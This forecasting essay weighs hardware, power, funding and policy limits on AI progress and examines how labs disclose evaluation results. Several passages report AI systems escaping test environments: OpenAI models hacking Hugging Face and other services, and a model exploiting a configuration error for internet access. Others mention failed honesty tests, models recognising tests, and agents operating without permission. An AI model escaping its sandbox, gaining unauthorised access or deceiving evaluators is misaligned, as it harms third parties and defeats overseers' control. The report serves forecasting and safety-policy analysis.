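
SK Hynix, which has about 57% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market, warned in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive had already predicted that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply. The bank UBS expects a shortage of DRAM, the main type of working memory, until at least the second quarter of 2028 (TechCentral, *More bad news for memory prices*).

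SK Hynix can see its own factory plans and order book, which no AI lab can. It also benefits when customers fear a shortage, because they sign long contracts at high prices. Such contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its warning about the next two years is easier to believe, since outsiders can check it against construction plans. Samsung and Micron don't expect their next big memory plants to start production until 2028. Whether the shortage lasts until 2030 depends just as much on demand, which SK Hynix can't see that far ahead.

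Supply can also keep growing during a shortage. Memory makers have been moving production from ordinary memory to HBM, which is one reason phones and computers have become more expensive. Suppose HBM uses 20% of all memory wafers and total production grows by 10% a year. Manufacturers could double HBM output in the first year by giving it 36% of wafers, and again in the second by giving it 66%. They couldn't double it a third time, because HBM would then need more wafers than the whole industry makes. So "a shortage until 2030" is compatible with fast growth in AI chips for a while, followed by a sharp slowdown. A forecaster would learn more from how many HBM units manufacturers plan to ship each year.

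### Power, and the queue in Texas

By July 2026, developers had asked ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, to connect 474 gigawatts (GW) of new demand, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand is 91 GW, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

For comparison, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is an average of about 108 GW over the year. The data centres in the Texas queue total about 427 GW, four times as much. Data centres don't draw full power all the time, but even so, most of this queue clearly won't be running by 2030. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the chair of the state's utility regulator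 said in June that a lot of the load would never come. Developers can file similar requests in several places, and Texas only recently began requiring them to disclose this.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to audit every data-centre project in the queue and paused approvals during the audit. ERCOT also halted its first joint study of the requests, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by early December, 95% of projects had answered the audit's roughly 250 questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and publish combined results.

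The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has the best private data on future computing power in the state because it can compare nearly all the projects there, while an AI lab knows only which of its own are serious.

The pause probably matters more for 2028 and later than for 2027, because a project that still lacked approval in August would usually have needed more than a year of construction anyway. Sites that generate all their own power, or are in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, may be exempt. The state's environmental agency also stopped issuing permits in September but resumed its reviews in November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

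Bypassing the grid by generating power on site is slower than it sounds, because turbines now take years to arrive and a data centre needs spare capacity. The IEA finds that a data centre relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings. One that uses 1 GW would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

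The IEA's projection also gives a rough idea of how fast computing power could grow. The agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which means multiplying by about 1.25 each year. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since 2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months. These rates equal annual growth factors of 2.3 and 3.3, so computation per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If average sites improve as quickly as record ones, the IEA's projection implies that AI compute will grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year (1.25 × 1.4).

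### What satellites show

Data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them in satellite pictures, building permits and company statements, then estimates their size from the cooling equipment outside. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans indicate how much heat it can remove, and

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

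IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself can use. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Given the error margin, the order of the first two could easily be wrong. Colossus 2 was still the largest by computing capacity.

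The Abilene figure shows roughly how far behind outsiders are. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI then estimated that the last two had started up around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 MW. Oracle had not confirmed the start-up when Kern wrote in late November. Anyone at OpenAI who uses the cluster would know whether those buildings were running, but they would be only weeks ahead of outsiders.

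The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for power kept doubling every 10 months, it would reach about 3,600 MW by then, so growth at the largest sites may be about to slow. But Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has begun, and a fast builder could start a larger one in 2027 and have it running by mid-2028.

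The tracker has two bigger gaps. It covers only about 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%, and it often doesn't show who is renting a site or how much of it they use. Lab staff can fill the second gap for their own company.

### What a lab knows about its own supply

The contracts in Anthropic's filing cover roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. SpaceX's AI division should provide its full capacity by December 2026, AMD's first chips should arrive in 2027, and another large batch of Google-designed chips should arrive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic generally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The filing doesn't disclose which deliveries are late or how many chips of each type are coming, but Anthropic's managers would know.

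Anthropic's accounts allow only a rough estimate of how it divides its compute. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill went on serving paying customers. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and internal use. So if Anthropic stopped serving everyone, it could increase its research compute by at most about half (8.95 / 5.93 ≈ 1.5). An outsider can't tell how much of the 66% went into one big training run and how much into thousands of small experiments. An employee with access to the schedule could, and would also have a good idea of the size of the next model.

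This knowledge doesn't extend to the industry as a whole. Suppose three labs each order 100,000 processors, but there is only enough memory for 240,000. The first lab gets everything it ordered, the second gets 90,000 and the third gets 50,000. Staff at the first lab see no shortage, while staff at the third see a severe one. The manufacturer can work out the total, but neither group can do so from its own deliveries. Unusually good supply may even mislead a lab's staff about the industry, since the lab's chips are ones that its rivals didn't get.

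A signed contract also doesn't guarantee a working cluster. Anthropic has agreed to pay the cloud company Lambda about $41.3 billion, but either side can cancel most of the deal if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time. In such cases the landlord may know more than Anthropic about whether the deal will go ahead.

### How efficiency reduces the need for hardware

Private lab data can still change a forecast of hardware limits, because a lab that trains more efficiently needs less hardware for the same capability. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

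growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in training efficiency

If the supply of compute grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year. If shortages cut supply growth to 1.25 times a year, effective compute still grows 3.75 times a year.

If a model needs 100 times today's effective compute, hardware growth alone, at 2.5 times a year, would take five years to provide it. With efficiency gains as well, it would take 27 months, or 42 months if shortages halve the 2.5 figure. If hardware instead grows 1.8 times a year, as the IEA's projection implies, it would take about 33 months with the same efficiency gains.

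The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency multiplies by about 2.8 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that it multiplies by about 4 each year. All these figures predate most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

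| Efficiency gain per year | Time to 100 times if supply grows 2.5 times a year | Time to 100 times if supply grows 1.25 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 37 months | 68 months |
| 3 times | 27 months | 42 months |
| 5.3 times | 21 months | 29 months |

An outsider who assumes a threefold gain and no hardware problems expects the model in 27 months. A lab that privately measures a 5.3-fold gain could still have it in 29 months despite a serious shortage. Someone inside such a lab could reasonably worry less about memory and power than an outsider does, even if they know less about them than SK Hynix or ERCOT.

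This argument assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate when hardware is scarce, but it may slow because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, the speed of research rises with compute to the power of 0.45. A year after supply growth fell from 2.5 to 1.25 times a year, labs would have half the experiment compute they would otherwise have had. With the same research labour, they would work at 0.5^0.45, or 0.73 times, the speed. A threefold annual gain in efficiency would shrink to 3^0.73, or about 2.2 times, and effective compute would grow 2.8 times a year instead of 3.75. After another year, effective compute growth would fall to about 2.25 times a year.

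More labour could make up for this. By the same formula, labs would need about 1.8 times as much to cancel out the first year's loss. AI agents might supply that much, but they would use chips that could otherwise run experiments. How much damage a shortage does depends on where a lab's recent gains came from. It would do less if most of them came from tests that used little compute and whose results held at full scale, which the lab can check in its own records.

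### Limits on what AI can do once it exists

Chips and power limit how soon labs can build a very capable AI. If labs do build one, other physical limits will constrain what it can do in the world, and labs have little data on those.

Robots are one example. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024. A fleet of a billion would be roughly 200 times as large. Reaching it would take nearly eight doublings, or about 8 years if the number doubles every year and 15 if it doubles every two. An AI that designed a much better robot on its first day would still need motors, metals and factories to build it. The AI might help expand those faster too, and American car makers' switch to building aircraft in the Second World War shows that industry can change quickly when a government pays for it. But AI labs mostly don't know how fast robot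 production could expand, while the companies that make robots and their parts do.

Medicine has delays that more intelligence can't remove. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however quickly an AI designed the drug. Suppose a treatment needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If AI cuts the laboratory work to six months, the total falls from 10 years to 6.5, and it can't fall below six unless the trials get shorter.

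Drug trials can sometimes move quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their Covid-19 vaccine on people in spring 2020 and had emergency authorisation in Britain and the United States by December. Infections were common, so the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed up within months, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. Faster reviews would help many other drugs, but researchers testing a drug meant to prevent dementia would still have to wait for people to age.

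These delays need not hold up the AI-built successor that Jack Clark describes, which requires no robots or patients. Nor need they hold up AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, since that definition covers only non-physical work. But they matter a great deal to anyone who forecasts a doubling of the economy or cures for most cancers. A lab employee who has watched a model design a promising molecule has good evidence about the first few years of a drug's development, but drug companies and regulators have the records of how long the rest takes.

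## Judging the risk of new laws, funding failures and halts

A shortage of memory chips or electrical transformers builds up over years, and a forecaster can follow it in delivery figures. A new law, a market crash or a halt in training can stop work within days. These events depend on decisions, such as a parliament passing a bill, investors refusing to buy shares, a jury reaching a verdict or a lab's managers switching off a training run. A forecaster can't predict such decisions from a training curve, so it helps to ask who makes each one and whether lab staff can anticipate it.

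Even a company's own staff can't always foresee its decisions. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees found out at the same time as the public.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

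Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, the night before, it had concluded it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules. It slowed Astra's development, as those rules required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay, so some officials may have known before the public did.

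OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will keep such models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards.

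The company also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

| Event | Who knew before the public | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | None |
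| Finding that Astra might be "critical", 6 August | Evaluators and managers | One day, or a few for those who saw early results |
| Two-week training pause | Research staff | At most a few weeks |
| Restart of the largest run, 28 August | Research staff | Four days |
| Restart after the September pause, 1 October | Research staff | About three weeks |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | Testers and managers | Unclear |

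Where the dates are public, OpenAI's staff were ahead by days or weeks. That is less than the 2.5 months Buck Shlegeris estimated for private lab information in general, and would hardly affect a forecast for 2028.

The July incident was different. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company therefore had relevant data before it understood what was happening, and employees couldn't use that data to update their forecasts until someone had read it.

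These halts were also short. The two training pauses totaled 25 days, and the summer one covered only some kinds of training. Replacing GPT-6.1 with GPT-6.2 delayed OpenAI's next public model by two to seven weeks, depending on when in October the company had planned to release it.

The new safeguards could delay research more than the pauses did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements slow releases. OpenAI had estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it monitors. If that applied to all of its research compute, 1/1.2, or 83%, would be left for the research itself. Greenblatt's formula would then give a research speed of 0.83^0.45 ≈ 0.92, which is 8% slower. Over three years, the delay would be about three months. The real delay is probably shorter because OpenAI monitors only part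 of its work this way, and only OpenAI knows how much.

### Governments, courts and rivals

Many legal dates are public long in advance. For example, the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. A lab knows better than outsiders whether its own models comply, but it doesn't know how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules.

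Even a law's published start date can change. The act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to begin in August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, in an amendment that took effect six days before the old deadline, according to The National Law Review. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Lobbyists who worked on either measure were better placed to predict its outcome than most AI researchers, regardless of which unreleased models the researchers had seen.

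New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's SB-53, mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Such laws could expose a problem that leads to a halt, but they don't stop training by themselves.

Neither does the White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The terms reported by the Associated Press cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. As KSL reports, the accord is voluntary, in keeping with an administration that has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The executives who negotiated it presumably knew what was coming, but their engineers could have learned more about it from political news than from training runs.

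Court rulings are even harder to predict from inside a lab. A federal jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, because he had sued too late (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers may have expected that argument to work, but data about the company's models would not have helped them predict this. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a pending lawsuit in which lab data might matter more. A coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm, so internal safety tests could become evidence.

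Rivals can also interrupt each other's business. In August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, and proposed a cutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI later extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that expanded it. A forecast based on OpenAI's August plan would have been wrong, even though its managers knew that plan better than anyone else.

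### What a lab knows about its funding

A lab's finance staff know how much cash it has, what it has promised to pay and how talks with investors are going. When a company lists its shares, it has to publish much of this.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to the company and the rest to earlier shareholders. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to large companies, which brings its new money to about $105 billion.

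Anthropic has also committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The new money covers the next year's payments one and a half times over, so an imminent funding failure looks unlikely. But it covers only 12% of the total. The payments due after that first year come to roughly $825 billion. At the annualised revenue of $81 billion that Anthropic had reached by the end of October, that equals about ten years of sales, before the company pays for anything else. So Anthropic has to grow a great deal, raise more money or get out of some contracts. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to generate positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030.

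The $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 is less alarming than it looks, because about $94 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar agreements that gained value as the company did. The operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, on revenue of about $17 billion. If investors stopped putting in money, Anthropic could probably keep selling Claude but would have to give up much of its planned expansion. A funding failure would therefore be closer to a slowdown in compute growth than to a halt. In the earlier example, halving the growth rate of compute increased the wait for a model that needs 100 times today's effective compute from 27 months to 42.

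OpenAI is still private, so its staff have a larger advantage over outsiders in knowing its finances than they would at a listed company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its own listing until next year. In late September, Bloomberg had reported a target of about $1.4 trillion. The lower figure may reflect weaker investor interest or different terms, and OpenAI's negotiators would know which.

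The best-known figure for OpenAI's cash needs dates from September 2025, when The Information reported that the company expected to burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. A revision that large suggests that even a lab's own finance staff can't reliably forecast its cash needs years ahead.

Labs know much less about the investors' side. Before Anthropic's shares were sold, its bankers spent weeks asking large investors what they would pay. The company's updated prospectus gave a range of $70 to $78 a share. Demand was strong enough for it to charge $83, and buyers on the open market then paid far more. At the closing price, the shares were worth about $14 billion more than the sellers had received. Not all of this gap was a forecasting error, because companies often set the price a little low on purpose.

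The rest of the market was falling. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the Nasdaq index dropped 2.3% that day and that investors were beginning to doubt that spending on AI would pay off soon. An Anthropic employee who knew everything about Claude's sales couldn't have said whether the fall would last another week or another year, because that might depend on interest rates, or on bad results at a company the employee had never worked with.

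A fall in technology shares could hurt a lab in several ways at once. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and AMD bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and some of them also sell it chips or computing capacity. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. If one big lab failed to pay its bills, its suppliers might cut this spending and become less willing to finance other labs. Each lab can see its own contracts, but not whether another lab is about to miss a payment.

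### Putting a halt into a forecast

Forecasters who can't predict a particular shock can still allow for the chance of one. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of an event that stops frontier development for a year. Over three years,

chance of at least one halt = 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 49%

expected delay = 3 × 0.2 × 1 year = 0.6 years.

A forecaster faces a 51% chance of no delay, a 38% chance of a one-year delay, a 10% chance of two years and a 1% chance of three. She could add the average delay of about 0.6 years to her average date, but that would hide this spread. Halts mostly extend the late end of a forecast.

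Jack Clark's forecast of an AI-built successor shows the effect on a deadline. He gave about 60% by the end of 2028 and, according to The Decoder, about 30% by 2027. Suppose the second figure means the end of that year, and that neither figure allows for halts. There is a 64% chance of no halt in 2027 or 2028, and a 32% chance of exactly one. A single halt leaves only one year of work, so the successor arrives in time only if it would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2027. The chance by the end of 2028 is then

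0.64 × 60% + 0.32 × 30% ≈ 48%.

If Clark had already allowed for halts, this would count them twice.

There isn't much evidence for the 20%. No halt of this kind has happened in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary year with a halt and one without, which gives 1/6, or 17% a year. Someone who starts counting in 2012, when deep learning took off, gets 1/16, or about 6%. The forecast depends heavily on this choice:

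| Chance of a one-year halt each year | Chance of at least one in three years | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.15 years |
| 10% | 27% | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 49% | 0.6 years |
| 30% | 66% | 0.9 years |

The calculation also assumes the same, independent chance of a halt each year, although a serious accident could raise the risk for a long time afterwards. It counts three years of work and assumes that no new halt begins during an old one. If a halted year also had a 20% chance of being followed immediately by another, three years of work would take 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 years on average, and the expected delay would be 0.75 years.

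Labs could make up some of the lost time if chip factories kept running while training stopped. In the earlier example, compute grew 2.5 times a year and training efficiency 3 times, for combined growth of 7.5 times a year. If a one-year halt stopped only the efficiency gains, labs would come out of it with 2.5 times the chips, missing only the factor of 3. Each halt would then set them back by ln 3 / ln 7.5, or about 0.55 years. But investors might not keep buying chips that nobody was allowed to train on.

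Perhaps most important, the calculation assumes that every leading lab stops. If three labs each had an independent 20% chance of halting in a given year, the chance of all three halting that year would be only 0.8%. If just one stops, it delays the frontier by at most the time the others need to catch up, which was little more than three months in o1's case. A law, a market crash or an accident that frightens every government could stop all three at once. These shared shocks matter more to a forecast about the whole field than any one lab's safety pause, and labs know the least about them.

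### When lab data leads to the halt

The chance of a halt can depend on what labs see in their models, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. In the Astra case, OpenAI's test results caused the delay. An employee who saw them in early August could have predicted it, because the company's published rules link a "critical" result to stronger safeguards. Anyone who saw GPT-6.1 fail its tests had good reason to doubt the October release, so lab data was some of the best evidence anyone could have had about a halt in this case.

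This weakens the case for setting lab data aside when forecasting shocks, at least where the lab makes the decision under a written rule. It also changes how much an insider's enthusiasm should shorten a forecast. Suppose a milestone takes two years if progress is fast and much longer if it is slow, and private data raises a forecaster's probability of fast progress from 30% to 60%. Without halts, her probability of seeing the milestone within two years rises by the same 30 points. But if fast progress alarms people enough to create a 30% chance of a one-year halt each year, the chance of two years without a halt is 0.7², or 49%. Her probability of seeing the milestone on time then rises from 15% to 29%, about half as much.

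Evidence of danger is a less reliable guide to what governments will do. The summer's security incidents led to many warnings, but the main American response by the end of September was a voluntary accord. Officials who see a model with alarming abilities may want to restrict it, or may want their own country to have it before a rival does. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and two weeks later investors eagerly bought the company's shares.

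Some insiders are pushing for a slowdown on the basis of their private evidence. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the industry to improve its models more slowly while safety research caught up. He also wanted labs to let outside evaluators work inside them. Moran reports his argument that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of that length would push back a forecast date by more than the 0.6 years in the halt calculation.

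Amodei's call is only weak evidence that a slowdown will happen. He can't make other labs join, and Anthropic was accelerating while he wrote. On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. Some of that pressure might come from the company's new shareholders. A forecaster would learn more if Anthropic named a test result that would make it stop.

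Jakub Pachocki's proposal goes further in that direction. OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* partly to support common limits on development. Labs would commit not to go past a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of a suitable advance is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He expects current methods for checking alignment to get worse as models learn to recognise tests, and he doubts that AI will improve safety research fast enough to keep pace with pretraining, according to Free Press Journal. He thinks a rush of pretraining advances could begin as soon as 2027, which would leave labs little time to agree on limits.

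International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A limit on pretraining loss would also leave labs free to improve their models in other ways, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and Pachocki concedes that progress will seem to slow near that floor even if small gains there bring large jumps in intelligence, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to a limit on compute alone, because labs keep getting more out of the same compute.

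Both men face opposition from people whose cooperation they need. Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta would have to join any common limit, implied earlier that month that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Hindustan Times asks whether a publicly traded Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap. Other critics want much more than pacing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on self-improving AI.

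If the labs did agree on a limit, their private data would become much more useful for predicting halts. Staff could use small training runs to estimate when their company would reach the limit. It would be much harder to predict how long the halt would last, because that would depend on a safety advance that nobody has made yet.

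## Checking what a lab discloses, and working through one insider forecast

A common limit on development would depend on what labs report about their own models, as does almost any outside forecast that uses lab data. Labs run many more tests than they announce, so if a lab can pick its best result, outsiders will probably hear about a striking one whether timelines are short or long.

Suppose a lab runs nine independent tests on a new model. Each has a 28% chance of a striking result if the timeline is short and a 19% chance if it is long. The chance of at least one striking result is then

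1 − (1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 95% if the timeline is short

1 − (1 − 0.19)⁹ ≈ 85% if it is long.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.12. A forecaster who gave a short timeline 30% should move to about 32% when she hears the announcement. She could learn much more from the same tests if the lab gave up its choice of what to publish:

| What the forecaster learns | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability of a short timeline |
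|---|---|---|
| The lab announces a striking result from one of its nine tests | 1.12 | 32% |
| The only test that the lab named beforehand gives a striking result | 1.47 | 39% |
| The lab publishes all nine results, and four are striking | 2.6 | 53% |
| The lab publishes all nine results, and one is striking | 0.57 | 20% |
| The lab announces nothing | 0.35 | 13% |

If just one test went well, a forecaster who hears only the announcement will raise her estimate, even though the full results would justify lowering it. The last row assumes that the lab would announce a striking result if it had one. If the lab hides its best work, its silence is much weaker evidence.

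*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes a team that published its failures. The mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. AI has since done far better mathematics, but the team's reporting is still a good example to copy, because without the figure of 700, readers would have been much more impressed by the one interesting solution.

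### What makes a disclosure stronger

A lab has less room to choose which results to disclose when it reports the same measure for every model. Anthropic has repeatedly tested how much Claude can speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up was 2.9-fold in May 2025, 16.5-fold that November, 30-fold in February 2026 and 52-fold in April. Clark adds that a person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. If Anthropic had dropped the test after a poor result, readers would have noticed the gap.

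But such a series can stop being useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research skill have saturated. The company now needs harder tests, and will know roughly how its current models do on them before choosing which to adopt.

A lab's disclosures are also more credible if some of them make it look bad. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that affected its assessment of known chemical and biological threats. This is some evidence that the company doesn't leave out everything embarrassing, though it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

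A lab should also decide in advance how it will respond to a result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, and should need a much stronger reason to relax a rule when an event is about to trigger it. The same standard should apply to changes in measurement, because if a lab redefines acceleration just before it reaches a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

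### What METR could see and what it could publish

Outside access can solve much of the selection problem, because evaluators can ask for results the lab would not have volunteered. At Anthropic, METR received most of what it requested, including the company's forecasts of a future model's results. Mowshowitz quotes METR's belief that the two employees it worked with most closely know more about measuring the acceleration than any other researchers at Anthropic. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR could not try the unreleased models and did not ask to.

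Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

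These terms protected readers from a misleading headline, since METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how METR reached them. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the growth rate is 1.9 times the earlier one. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to trust METR's interpretation of records they can't see.

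In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR writes that the public must rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal". In the German version at uncutnews.ch, METR admits that the report falls short of what it calls evidence transparency, because readers can't easily assess the evidence themselves or reconcile it with other sources.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on commercial grounds. He also argued that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap and so worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic was right to make them, but said the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

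The roadmap argument is serious, because a rival that learned which methods had worked could skip months of failed experiments. But it is a weaker reason to keep the evidence from people who don't build models. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to see the full report. Anthropic could also show it to a second group of evaluators under the same confidentiality terms and let them publish whether they agree with METR.

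Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's spring study of four companies, which examined whether AI agents could operate inside a lab without permission. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since a rival gains far more from knowing how a lab trains more efficiently than from knowing how well it monitors its agents. If so, the evidence that would help most with timelines is also what labs are least willing to publish.

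METR (2026) used four criteria to judge redactions in an earlier review: how much the company removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. Any reader of a redacted assessment could ask the same questions. For the November study, the answers to the first and last are clearly bad for readers, while the answers to the other two depend on how much one fears a faster race.

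### How Anthropic's public report understated the speed-up

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below twofold. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

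The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. A reader who took it to mean that any value between 1 and 2 was equally likely would have expected 1.5 on average.

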